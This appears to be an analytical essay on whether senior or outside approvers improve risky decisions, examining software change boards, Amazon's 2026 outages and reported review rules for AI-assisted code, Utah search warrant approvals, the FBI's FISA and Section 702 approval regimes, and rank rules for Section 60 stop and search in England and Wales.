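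Firms with fewer incidents from failed changes also drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to work out what a change might affect. Participants in the FCA's workshops wanted firms to choose board members carefully and to have both technical and business specialists review changes. This is evidence for choosing approvers by what they know, but it is little evidence on whether they should be senior. Most of the company directors who answered a confidential questionnaire were confident that they could assess risks and approve major technology changes, but their confidence is not evidence of how many bad changes they would catch.

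### Outside approvers and colleagues

DORA, a software delivery research programme now part of Google, has compared outside approvers with colleagues more directly. It surveys software workers about how their teams operate and how quickly and reliably they release changes, then looks for statistical relationships between the answers. Its 2019 *State of DevOps Report* found that approval by a change board or senior manager outside the team was associated with worse delivery performance. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of releases that cause a failure.

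Change boards plausibly slow software delivery. If a board meets every two weeks, a change that becomes ready at a random time waits a week on average before anyone discusses it.

The finding on failures is harder to interpret, because finding no evidence of a benefit does not show that there is none. DORA notes that organisations often respond to instability by adding approvals, so those with fragile systems probably have more boards. Boards could therefore be reducing a high failure rate to an ordinary one, and a survey that compared teams at one moment would show no difference. The survey also relies on people's accounts of their own teams, and someone who resents the board may remember its mistakes more readily than its successes.

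This research is also hard to use against senior approval, because DORA groups change boards and senior managers together as approvers outside the team. A senior engineer who works on the code every day and reviews a colleague's change would count as a peer. The comparison therefore mixes an approver's rank with their distance from the work, and DORA explains its result by distance, since people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. The research gives some support to keeping approval close to the code, but none to preferring junior approvers over senior ones.

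DORA recommends that a colleague review each change when the developer submits it, with automated tests to catch faults and extra scrutiny for changes that look high-risk. Peer review also satisfies segregation of duties, a common regulatory requirement that someone other than the author approve a change. Change boards would still coordinate teams and advise on decisions such as whether an earlier launch is worth the added business risk.

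A separate survey by the research firm Forrester found less evidence against boards, but no more evidence that they help. *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability (how much of the time systems are working), business results or change failure rates. Effective change management, however, correlated strongly with availability. That result may be partly circular, because people whose systems rarely fail are likely to call their process effective. Forrester also points out that the research behind DORA's reports compares centralised with decentralised approval, so it can't show that a company would do as well with no process at all.

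Forrester's result concerns boards that review every change, regardless of risk. A board that reviews only dangerous changes could do much better than one that must also approve spelling corrections.

### Why slow approval makes changes bigger

When each approval takes two weeks, a team has good reason to batch its changes, saving them up to submit together. DORA's data supported the hypothesis that heavy approval processes lead to more failures by making releases larger and less frequent.

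To see the effect of batching, suppose a team makes 20 edits in two weeks, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious fault.

| How the team releases 20 edits | Chance that a release contains a fault | Edits to search after a failure | Other edits held up if one looks doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 releases of one edit | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| Four releases of five edits | 4.9% | 5 | 4 |
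| One release of 20 edits | 18.2% | 20 | 19 |

The team produces 0.2 faulty edits on average in all three rows, so batching doesn't create these faults, but it makes them harder to find and remove. If the app crashes after the release of 20, any of the 20 edits could be the cause, and restoring the old version also undoes the good ones. The edits may also interfere with one another, and 20 edits make 190 pairs. A board that spends an hour on the batch has three minutes for each edit.

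Batching also makes it harder for a board to refuse a change. If a board member has doubts about one edit, turning down the bundle holds up 19 others, some of which customers may be waiting for. This gives the board a reason to let the doubtful edit through, so a slow board may catch a smaller share of faulty edits as well as cause longer delays. If the faulty release causes an outage, managers may require more approvals, which lengthen the wait and make the next bundle bigger, a pattern DORA calls a vicious cycle.

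The FCA also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had more success with their changes. But in the table, the team that releases everything at once has a failure rate about 18 times as high as that of the team that releases edits singly, even though both release the same number of faults to customers. Any measure of failures per release will therefore favour small releases. Such a measure may also make boards look worse than they are in DORA's survey, if teams with boards release larger bundles. Counting the harm per month, or per thousand edits, would be fairer.

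The FCA's measure of success also included the severity and length of incidents and whether customers noticed them, so this arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But firms that released frequently also had other advantages. Of those that released at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated the process of putting changes live, and frequent releasers tended to have less legacy technology. However, firms that did more of their work under DevOps, an approach that joins development and operations teams and often involves frequent releases, had slightly more failures. The FCA drew no firm conclusion from this because the sample was small.

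The reasoning for small releases is therefore stronger than the statistical evidence. One edit is easier for a reviewer to understand than 20, and easier for a team to undo. Small releases matter more with AI coding tools, because developers using them can produce many more edits between board meetings.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a week in early March 2026 when Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents, including one that locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports that Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, helped cause a disruption on March 2 in which customers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. NDTV also reports that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders on March 5 after someone put a change live without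 going through the formal documentation and approval process.

The Financial Times then reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's summary, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. An internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, Amazon deleted the reference to AI from a document before the meeting to discuss the outages.

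Amazon disputed most of this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. In the incident that did involve AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Rogelberg reports that the company also specifically denied the rule about junior and mid-level engineers (*'Proceed with caution'*, 2026).

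The accounts conflict less than they seem to. NDTV, again citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems. Engineers had to get two people to review any code change, record the change in an approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction". As reported, the rule applied whether or not AI had helped with the change, and it didn't specify the reviewers' rank. Amazon could therefore have introduced it and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI-assisted work. Treadwell may also have proposed senior sign-off and then dropped it. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

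If the senior sign-off rule did exist, it would not have prevented the largest reported loss of orders unless Amazon also enforced it, because the March 5 change went live through a bypass and no senior approver would have seen it. Senior review is more likely to have helped in the wiki incident, because an experienced engineer might have known that the page was out of date. But a rule for AI-written code would not have applied, since no AI wrote the code. A rule for "AI-assisted" changes would have applied only if the engineer counted advice from an AI tool as assistance.

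Such a rule would also have been hard to apply at scale. Suppose one senior engineer covers eight colleagues, each of whom submits five AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes per review, the 40 changes take ten hours. The senior engineer can let them queue, which encourages batching, or skim them, as many users do with permission prompts. A rule limited to 335 critical systems is more workable because it exempts most changes.

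Amazon does not appear to have published any results from the reset, which should have ended around June, so the episode provides no evidence that senior review of AI-assisted changes works. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents Amazon's extra senior reviews as established fact, and recommends that other businesses require senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers.

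Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has since argued in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* that having a person approve an AI system's actions "isn't necessarily the gold standard", because people aren't consistent. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, shared an October memo that put AI at the centre of the company's future engineering practice. It favoured judging engineers by long-term outcomes, while acknowledging that these can arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends.

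The reset would have been hard to evaluate for the same reason. Four severe incidents in a week is unusually many, so later weeks would probably have been better even if Amazon had changed nothing. The reset also introduced a second reviewer, more documentation and automated checks at the same time, so a real improvement could have come from any of them. Amazon could have learned much more by randomly assigning half of the 335 systems to get only the automated checks and the other half to get both the checks and two reviewers.

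## Judges and senior officials who approve searches and surveillance

American police generally need a judge's approval before they search a home. Unlike most members of a change board, the judge doesn't work for the organisation making the request and has no deadline that depends on the answer. For some kinds of surveillance, the FBI also needs the signature of its director or deputy director. If an approver's credentials, independence and rank make approval work, the effect should be visible in these systems.

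### Search warrants in Utah

To get a warrant, an officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts that justify the search. The judge decides whether it establishes probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. In Utah, an electronic system alerts the judge on call and records, to the second, when the judge opens the affidavit and when the judge decides.

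*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to analyse 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers made to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% at first submission and 98% in the end. Including them lowers the rates to 90% and 97%, according to Langer's review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

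Of every 100 requests, about ten failed the first time because the judge refused them or the officer withdrew them, but seven of those ten later succeeded. One officer submitted a request 17 times. Some officers may have found better evidence before trying again, while others may only have improved the wording.

The median review took three minutes. Approvals took 2 minutes 50 seconds and refusals nearly seven minutes, and judges decided about a tenth of all requests within one minute. Refusals may take longer partly because the judge has to give a reason, but judges may also expect to approve requests and slow down when something looks wrong. The electronic system doesn't seem to explain the speed. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which observers watched 84 warrant proceedings, with a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

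### How much of an affidavit judges read

*Unwarranted Warrants?* concludes that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the warrants they approved. The researchers inferred this by comparing each approved affidavit's word count with the time the judge had it open, and checking whether a person reading at 350, 450, 550 or 650 words a minute could have finished. The average adult reads non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, though lawyers probably read legal documents faster.

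The median affidavit has 979 words, which an average adult would take just over four minutes to read. A judge would have to read about 345 words a minute to finish it in the median approval time, so "at least half" is a reasonable estimate for a judge who reads everything and reads somewhat faster than average.

But judges have little reason to read the standard legal language in affidavits or the passage on the officer's training, known as the "hero statement". When the researchers used a language model to pick out the facts of each case, the median length fell to 465 words. An average adult could read those in about two minutes, which leaves 50 seconds of the median approval time to think and issue the warrant. The model tended to miss some of the facts, so the true margin is smaller. Even so, a typical judge had time to read most of the relevant facts, so the claim about half of all warrants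 is weaker evidence of carelessness than it sounds.

The fastest approvals are harder to defend. Judges approved 1,863 warrants within a minute, not counting drink-driving cases and resubmissions, and the median time was 43 seconds. The facts alone had a median length of 438 words, so a judge would have had to read about 600 words a minute, roughly the speed at which people scan a page for a particular word. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking, though the affidavit had nearly 2,700 words and was dense with facts.

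The researchers also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 is a perfect match). In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo takes this as a sign of "perfunctory reading". But the weak correlation may have more to do with how review time was recorded. If a judge opens an affidavit and then goes to dinner for an hour, that hour counts as review time, and a few such cases can hide a real relationship. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found that each additional 600 words added about a minute. Judges apparently spend longer on long affidavits, but not long enough to read the extra text closely.

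### Whether the requests were simply good

Judges may have refused few requests because few deserved refusal. Officers don't want to waste time on requests that will fail, and in some districts a prosecutor commonly reads the affidavit first. The legal standard is also low. In 1982, researchers asked 166 American judges what level of certainty probable cause requires. Their answers averaged about 45% and ranged from 10% to 90%.

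De Figueiredo and colleagues tested several versions of this reply. Drink-driving warrants are short and repetitive, and officers need them quickly because the alcohol is leaving the suspect's blood. Excluding these warrants raises the median approval time by only 21 seconds. Counting only first submissions adds three seconds. Removing affidavits that closely resemble others, which a judge could reasonably skim, shortens the median slightly. Easy cases therefore don't explain the speed, but none of these checks tests whether the approved warrants deserved approval.

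To find that out, the researchers read 231 approved warrants chosen at random. Most were sound, as they expected, but several had weak grounds. One let police take DNA from two people because officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat, with no explanation of what the DNA would prove. The article doesn't give the exact number of weak warrants, but if there were five, the same rate across the state would mean about 650 in under three years. The state doesn't keep refused requests, so the researchers couldn't review those, and nobody can calculate what share of poorly supported requests the judges refuse.

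Some judges approved almost every request while others approved less than 80%, and within a single district the gap could reach 15 or 20 percentage points. If nearly all requests were good and judges applied the same standard, their refusal rates should be similar. If two judges see similar requests and one refuses a fifth of them while the other refuses none, at least one of them is often wrong, though the figures don't show which.

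However, the way the researchers calculated these rates may exaggerate the gap. Records of approved warrants name the judge, but records of refusals don't, so de Figueiredo and colleagues assigned each refusal to the judge who seemed to be on call. This method counted a backup judge's refusals against the on-call judge but still credited the backup with every approval, so a frequent backup would look lenient even if they weren't. The rates could also understate the gap, because officers told the researchers that they sometimes hold a request until a friendlier judge comes on duty. If they do this mostly with weak requests, lenient judges approve more even though they receive worse requests than strict ones.

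The differences in speed don't have the same problem, since they come only from approved warrants. In the most extreme cases, a judge's median time was nine or ten times that of the district's fastest judge. Officers' screening can't easily explain such gaps, because judges in a district should receive broadly similar requests over time.

The study also has some rare evidence on seniority. Judges spent about 13 seconds less on each approved warrant for every additional year on the bench, or about two minutes less for ten more years. In the full data, length of service didn't clearly predict how often a judge approved requests, but legal training did. Judges with a law degree had 0.4 times the odds of approving a request compared with other judges. If judges without a law degree approved 97% of requests, judges with one would approve about 93%. Former prosecutors also approved less often than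 judges who had never been prosecutors.

These results favour choosing approvers for relevant training rather than years in the job, but only weakly. Fewer than one judge in ten lacked a law degree, and those judges were concentrated in a few districts. Senior judges may also be able to choose shifts with simpler cases. A higher refusal rate improves decisions only if the additional refusals are correct.

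Judges rarely find out whether a search they approved turned up anything, so they get little chance to learn from their mistakes. Defendants can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but in a study of 7,500 cases in three states, they tried this with physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. A judge who has approved requests for 20 years may therefore have had almost no feedback on those decisions.

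Even a slow and careful judge hears only from the police, because telling the suspect would defeat the purpose of the search. In March 2020, police killed Breonna Taylor in her home in Louisville during a search that a judge had approved. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite reports that the judge signed five warrants for forced entry within 12 minutes. Later investigations found that officers had lied under oath to get the warrant. With more time, the judge might have noticed that the grounds for a forced entry were weak, but would not necessarily have discovered the lie.

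### The Carter Page applications

Applications to monitor suspected foreign agents inside the United States need approval from much more senior officials. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a top official, usually the FBI's director or deputy director, certifies the application. The attorney general or another of the Justice Department's most senior officials then approves it, and a judge on a special court makes the final decision. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FBI obtained four successive orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. James Comey, the FBI's director, signed the first three applications, and Andrew McCabe, then acting director, signed the fourth.

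The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), later reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. Its *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) identified 17 significant errors and omissions, seven of them in the first application. Many concerned facts that the FBI already had but that were missing from the text the senior officials signed.

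For example, the applications treated Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers as suspicious. Another American agency had told the FBI's investigators that it had approved Page as a contact from 2008 to 2013 and that he had told it about some of his meetings with those officers. The applications left this out. They also presented Page as a go-between for Paul Manafort, the campaign's chairman, but omitted Page's statement to an FBI informant that he had never met Manafort.

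The omissions became more serious as the surveillance continued. The FBI had relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017, agents interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted important parts of the reports. In the next two renewal applications, the FBI still relied on the reports and described the source as truthful and cooperative, without disclosing the contradictions. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email about Page's relationship with the other agency so that it said Page had not been its source. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

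A signer could have read every word of these applications without learning any of this. Adding more senior people did little to reduce this information distance. Even officials who think independently will make the same mistake if they all read a document that omits the same fact.

Questions from outside the investigating team did help once. A Justice Department lawyer who knew enough to suspect that something was missing pressed the FBI about whether Steele had political backers, and the first application then included a footnote about the likely political purpose of his research. The FBI's leaders heard about the lawyer's concern and supported going ahead anyway.

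To check accuracy, the FBI required agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in an application. This can expose an unsupported claim, but it can't easily reveal that an agent left out a fact.

The Inspector General examined 29 other applications from eight FBI field offices to find out whether the Page case was unusual. A memorandum in March 2020 reported that the FBI couldn't find the supporting files for four of them, and that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements. By the time of the full audit in September 2021, the FBI and the Justice Department had told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications. They considered four of these errors material, meaning serious enough to bear on the court's decision.

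Careless paperwork was therefore normal, even though a senior official had signed every application. Serious errors look much rarer than in the Page case, but the two investigations aren't comparable. The auditors mainly checked statements in the applications against their supporting files, whereas the Page investigators searched a large record for what agents had left out. A similar search for the other 29 applications might have found more omissions, though politically charged investigations may also be more prone to them.

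### Approval tiers for searching Section 702 data

The FBI has also required approval for much smaller decisions. Section 702 of FISA lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. This includes their communications with Americans. FBI staff can search what the bureau receives for an American's name, telephone number or email address. They must have specific facts that make each search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

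For years, FBI staff broke this rule on a large scale. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes improper searches on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, people arrested during the 2020 protests, and members of Congress. In 2019 the FBI began requiring a written reason for each search about an American, but staff could choose one from a drop-down menu, and large violations continued.

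It then introduced tiered approval. From June 2021, a batch of 100 or more searches needed an FBI lawyer's approval, and from September 2023 every batch did. From March 2022, searches about sensitive subjects such as politicians and journalists needed approval from both the deputy director and a senior lawyer, while those about religious organisations needed only a lawyer's. In April 2024, Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about a US person (broadly, an American citizen or permanent resident) in advance, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The FBI chose to accept approval only from lawyers.

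In the summer of 2021, the FBI also began requiring staff to opt in before a general search of its systems would include Section 702 data. Until then, general searches included this data unless the user excluded it, and many staff broke the rules without knowing they were searching it.

The table shows the official yearly counts of searches about Americans alongside the main rule changes. The 2021 to 2023 counts are rounded figures from the US intelligence community's annual transparency reports. The last two counts come from an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

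| Year to November | Searches | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,965,000 | Opt-in default; lawyer approval for large batches; reasons in the user's own words |
| 2022 | 119,000 | Top-level approval for sensitive subjects; new training |
| 2023 | 57,000 | Penalties for repeated mistakes; lawyer approval for all batches; reason required before the search |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Prior approval for every search about a US person |
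| 2025 | 7,413 | Lawyer-only approval continued |

### Separating the approvals from the default

The number of searches fell most after the summer of 2021, when the FBI changed the default and began requiring lawyers to approve large batches at almost the same time. More than half of the searches in 2021 came from a few very large batches about possible victims of foreign hackers, which might not have recurred anyway. Even if two-thirds of that year's searches were exceptional, the number of other searches fell by almost 90%.

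Yearly totals don't show how much of this fall came from the opt-in default and how much from the approvals, but the two changes prevent different mistakes. Someone who doesn't realise that a search includes Section 702 data won't ask a lawyer for permission. The default prevents that mistake without any review. It doesn't stop an analyst who deliberately searches for 19,000 donors, wrongly believing that the rules allow it. A lawyer can stop that, and refusing one such request prevents thousands of improper searches.

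There is some direct evidence that batch approval worked. Justice Department reviewers credited it with improving compliance, and their 2023 reviews found no large batches that broke the search standard. Approval for sensitive subjects worked less well because it depended on staff recognising which searches needed it. Staff sometimes ran these searches without asking, most often because they had misunderstood which subjects the rule covered.

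The 2024 rule is weaker evidence for approval than it first appears, because most of that year's drop in searches came before the rule took effect. Searches fell by about 90%, and the default had changed too long before to be an obvious cause. But the rule began on April 20, almost five months into the counting year. At 2023's average pace, the FBI would have run about 22,000 searches by then. It ran only 5,518 in the whole year. Even if all of those came before April 20, the pace had already fallen by about three-quarters.

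Changes the FBI made in September 2023 could account for much of that earlier drop. It extended batch approval and required a reason before each search. It also removed FISA data from a system that let staff search many databases at once. Like the opt-in default, this removal made it harder to search the data by accident.

Compliance also improved before Congress required approval for every search. An internal FBI audit found that 82% of searches met the standard before the 2021 reforms and 96% did afterward. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, gives a rate of 98.9% for searches about US persons after the 2024 law. These figures are only roughly comparable because the reviewers and samples differed, and they cover only searches that the FBI recorded. DOJ OIG found that a filtering tool in the main search system had generated searches that the FBI didn't track, and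 an approval rule can't reliably cover those.

Rough arithmetic suggests the drop in volume mattered more than the better compliance rate. If 4% of the searches in 2022 broke the rules, nearly 4,800 were improper. At 1.1%, about 60 of the 5,518 searches in 2024 would have been improper. The number of searches fell by more than 95%, while the error rate fell by nearly three-quarters.

After-the-fact review may also have contributed to the improvement after April 2024. The same law required the Justice Department to audit every search about a US person within 180 days. Staff involved in a violation immediately lose access to the raw data while the FBI reviews the case. Unlike a judge approving search warrants in Utah, an FBI analyst therefore has good reason to expect that somebody will find a mistake and trace it back to them. Witnesses told DOJ OIG that the 2024 reforms had helped, but nobody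 tested the approvals and the audits separately. DOJ OIG also warned that one year of good results doesn't show that the improvement will last.

There is also no test of whether lawyers are better approvers than supervisors. In deciding whether to let supervisors approve searches, DOJ OIG took into account that compliance had improved after the FBI limited approval to lawyers. That is a sensible reason for caution, since many earlier violations came from misunderstanding a legal standard. But the FBI introduced lawyer-only approval on the same day as universal approval, so there was never a group of supervisors to compare the lawyers with.

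How much harm the approvals do is even less clear. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told DOJ OIG they were very concerned that staff had stopped running searches they should run, and might miss a serious threat as a result. Refusal rates and compliance figures don't count sound searches that analysts never request. To estimate how often this happens, the FBI could take pre-reform investigations in which a search about an American produced something important, remove the results, and ask current staff whether they would request the same search.

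## Raising and lowering the rank needed for police stop and search

The FBI changed so much at once that nobody can isolate the effect of its approvers' rank. Police in England and Wales offer a cleaner comparison. In 2014 they raised the rank needed to approve one kind of search, and in 2019 they lowered it again, while the decision stayed much the same.

Police normally need reasonable grounds to suspect someone before searching them. Section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lifts that requirement in a chosen area for a limited time. An officer of high enough rank can authorise the power if they reasonably believe that serious violence may happen there, and constables can then search anyone in the area for weapons. An inspector might do this after a stabbing if the police expect a revenge attack. As with the FBI's batch approvals, one authorisation covers many searches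 that the approver never considers individually.

An inspector is two ranks above a constable and often works alongside the officers who will do the searches. A chief officer, meaning an assistant chief constable or above, is at least four ranks above an inspector.

### Searches fell before the required rank rose

The law has let inspectors authorise Section 60 searches since 1997. In August 2014, the Home Office asked forces, under a voluntary scheme, to leave the decision to chief officers. The government dropped that condition for seven forces in spring 2019 and for the rest that August, then made the change permanent in 2022. The table combines figures from *The section 60 stop and search pilot*, a Home Office analysis by Diver, Dewar and colleagues (2023), and *Report on the Criminal Justice Alliance’s super-complaint*, by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS.

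| Year to March | Section 60 searches | Rank needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | about 150,000 | Inspector |
| 2013 | about 5,000 | Inspector |
| 2015 | 1,061 | Chief officer from August 2014 |
| 2017 | 631 | Chief officer |
| 2018 | 2,503 | Chief officer |
| 2019 | 13,415 | Chief officer |
| 2020 | 18,081 | Inspector from April or August 2019 |
| 2021 | about 9,000 | Inspector |
| 2022 | 4,341 | Inspector |

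Searches had already fallen by about 97% before the scheme began. The largest rise in the table, more than fivefold, came in the last year of chief-officer approval. Searches later fell by three-quarters in two years while inspectors still had the power to approve them, though pandemic restrictions probably explain some of that fall. Other influences clearly affect the number of searches more than rank does. The Police Foundation's *How Stop and Search is used* (2024) notes that people have linked the swings in stop and search as a whole to the attitudes of successive Home Secretaries. One set out to reduce it in 2014, and another favoured it in 2018 as a response to knife crime.

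Besides changing the rank, the 2014 scheme required the approver to believe that serious violence *will* happen, not just that it *may*. It also cut the initial limit on authorisations from 24 hours to 15 and required forces to tell the public about them. In 2015, the police watchdog found that only 11 of 43 forces were complying with every part of the scheme.

*Stop and search section 60 relaxation* (2022), the Home Office's equality assessment, reports that 2.8% of Section 60 searches led to an arrest in 2008–09, compared with 11.6% in 2016–17, which seems to be evidence for senior approval. But the number of arrests fell from roughly 4,200 to about 70 over the same period, and by 2018–19 the arrest rate had fallen to 4.7%, although chief officers were still deciding. Police may search the most likely suspects first, so that the rate drops as they search more people. That can't be the whole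 explanation, because the rate stayed at about 4% when searches halved in 2020–21.

Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of the 2014 rank change on violence. Piquero and Sherman (2025), in *Did More Stop and Search by Police Cause Less Knife Injury*, analysed 183 months of London data covering 4.3 million searches. They link a fall in searches in 2014 to more knife injuries and a rise in 2018 to fewer, according to *March 2025*, a critical summary by stopwatchuk (2025). But they count searches of every kind, and most of those needed no advance approval. Tiratelli, Quinton and Bradford, summarising their own study of London for Policy@Manchester (2018), call the effect of stop and search on crime "marginal, at best".

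Operation BLUNT 2, a campaign against knife crime in London, provides better evidence about Section 60 itself. In its first year, the Metropolitan Police's Section 60 searches rose from about 34,000 to 123,000. McCandless, Feist and colleagues (2016), in *Do initiatives involving substantial increases in stop and search reduce crime?*, compared ten priority boroughs with others and found no statistically significant effect on crime, although they could have missed effects on particular streets. If a surge that large had no visible effect across a borough, any effect from the much smaller changes a new rank rule might bring would be very hard to detect.

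### What happened when inspectors took over

The 2019 change, which the Home Office called a pilot, altered who made the decisions. In six forces with detailed records, chief officers gave 98% of authorisations in the comparison period and 4% during the pilot. Across all forces in the pilot, inspectors gave 85% and chief officers 5%. Total authorisations in the six forces rose from 434 to 709.

Compared with the whole previous year, searches during the pilot rose by 9% in the seven original pilot forces and by 29% nationally. Nationally, officers made about 3,850 more searches but only 40 more arrests, so the arrest rate fell from 4.7% to 3.9%. We would expect this if inspectors approved weaker cases than chief officers had, but Diver and colleagues explain why nobody can attribute the change to the approvers' rank.

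Ordinary searches, which require suspicion of a particular person and weren't part of the pilot, rose even faster, by 52% in the year to March 2020 compared with 35% for Section 60 searches. Relative to ordinary searches, Section 60 use fell by about a tenth. Easier approval is unlikely to have discouraged the police from using the power. Forces were probably searching more anyway because of concern about knife crime, which had a larger effect on ordinary searches.

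At the same time, the Treasury set aside £100 million to tackle serious violence, mostly for extra policing in the 18 forces with the highest share of hospital admissions for knife injuries. Those forces accounted for 86% of the national increase in Section 60 searches, though some of them didn't use the power at all that year.

The government had also lowered the required certainty from "will" back to "may". *The section 60 stop and search pilot* (Smith, Dewar and colleagues, 2023), a second Home Office study, draws on interviews with 51 police officers and 11 people who lead community scrutiny of searches. Some interviewees took "will" to mean a chance of at least seven in ten, and "may" to mean between two and six in ten. On those figures, an inspector could properly approve many requests that a chief officer would have had to refuse a year earlier, even if both judged the danger to be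 the same. Officers generally thought that most of the pilot's authorisations would have met the old standard too, but they were assessing their own force's decisions.

### Larger authorisations under chief officers

During the pilot, each authorisation by a chief officer led to 96 searches on average, compared with 15 for an inspector's. Most of this gap comes from large public events, which chief officers often plan. Two authorisations for the Notting Hill Carnival produced a very large number of searches. Without those two and some incomplete records, the averages were 27 and 16. Once Diver and colleagues accounted for how long each authorisation lasted, the reason for it and the day of the week, rank no longer predicted the number of searches.

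The before-and-after figures are more informative because the carnival happens every year. Searches rose by 26% in London and Merseyside combined after both moved away from chief-officer approval. The published counts imply that authorisations rose by at least 59%, so the average number of searches per authorisation fell from at least 25 to about 20. The typical authorised area also shrank in London, from 19.1 to 16 square kilometres, but it grew in Merseyside, where there were few earlier cases to compare.

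Quicker approval may have encouraged smaller authorisations, just as it encourages smaller batches of software changes. But the lower standard of certainty could have had the same effect by adding authorisations for vaguer threats, where officers found fewer people worth searching. A force with a fixed number of officers also can't search as many people under each authorisation when it has more authorisations running at once.

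Authorisations that led to more searches were less productive. When officers made one to ten searches under an authorisation, 13% of the searches led to an arrest or another formal outcome, compared with 7% when they made 51 to 60. If smaller authorisations caused better searching, lowering the rank should have raised the arrest rate, but the rate fell. The smaller authorisations may just have been responses to more specific threats.

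### The force that kept chief officers

West Midlands Police was one of the seven original forces but still required approval from an assistant chief constable. Its Section 60 searches fell by 85%, from 2,041 to 316, while searches by the other six forces rose by 28% in total. The elected police and crime commissioner, David Jamieson, said that the force hadn't lowered the rank because it "didn't need to" (StopWatch's *West Midlands police commissioner* (2019)).

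The contrast is weak evidence that senior approval can restrain use. West Midlands required a chief officer's approval in both years, so the rule alone can't explain why searches fell from the first year to the second. In the first year, the force made more Section 60 searches than any other outside London. Over the two years, it used authorisations covering the whole city of Birmingham, the largest area in the Home Office data. By 2021–22 it was again among the heaviest users. Local policy or the amount of violence may have changed much more than the approvers' judgement.

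Chief-officer approval may have kept West Midlands from joining a national increase. We can't tell without knowing what the force would have done if inspectors had made the decisions, and that is hard to estimate from a single force whose use of the power varies this much from year to year.

### Speed, local knowledge and detachment

Officers interviewed by Smith and colleagues mostly welcomed the lower rank requirement because it made approval faster. In one force, several said that approval had taken at least two hours under the old rule, and another said that it now took 45 minutes to an hour. An hour can matter when the police expect a revenge attack the same evening. One interviewee thought the old process had discouraged people from asking for approval at all.

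Inspectors also knew the area, its gangs and its community tensions, whereas a chief officer had to learn about them from a briefing. But some officers thought the chief officer's distance was an advantage. One force's lead on stop and search described a chief officer at home at the weekend, taking a call about a stabbing. Someone on the spot would feel the tension and probably decide differently, so moving the decision up could, the lead said, "take the sort of passion and emotion out of it". An inspector might also be tempted to authorise searches to help a team that was struggling to find grounds for ordinary ones.

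The main worry was that decisions would become less consistent, because the change gave the power to thousands more officers and inspectors vary more in experience than chief officers do. Most community scrutiny leads preferred senior approval for this reason and because they thought chief officers were more impartial. Interviewees offered little evidence that these fears had come true. That is only mildly reassuring, since the forces themselves put forward the officers for interview and an inspector on one shift may know little about what another approves.

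Lowering the rank removed the need for a senior officer's approval, and often for any second opinion. Under the old rule, the request generally came from an inspector, who then had to persuade a chief officer. Under the new rule, the same inspector could often make the decision alone and fill in the form.

Most of the forces that Smith and colleagues studied restored some of that check. In some, a more senior officer discussed the request beforehand or ratified it immediately. Others held a review the next day or every month. Formal authority had moved down to inspectors, but their superiors could still influence the decision, so the pilot was a weaker test of junior approval than the 85% figure suggests.

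### How good the decisions were

The written reasons are weak evidence that senior approval improved preparation. Diver and colleagues read 143 authorisation forms and found that those signed by chief officers more often mentioned alternative tactics, statistics or intelligence about future violence. Officers may have prepared more carefully because they had to convince someone senior. But the old standard also required stronger evidence, the forms weren't a random sample, and inspectors may have considered the same things without writing them down.

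However, inspectors' authorisations were more often followed by at least one arrest (43%) than chief officers' (32%), excluding the carnival and authorisations with no searches. Chief officers gave only 31 of these authorisations, so chance could easily explain the difference, and rank didn't significantly predict arrests after adjustment for other factors.

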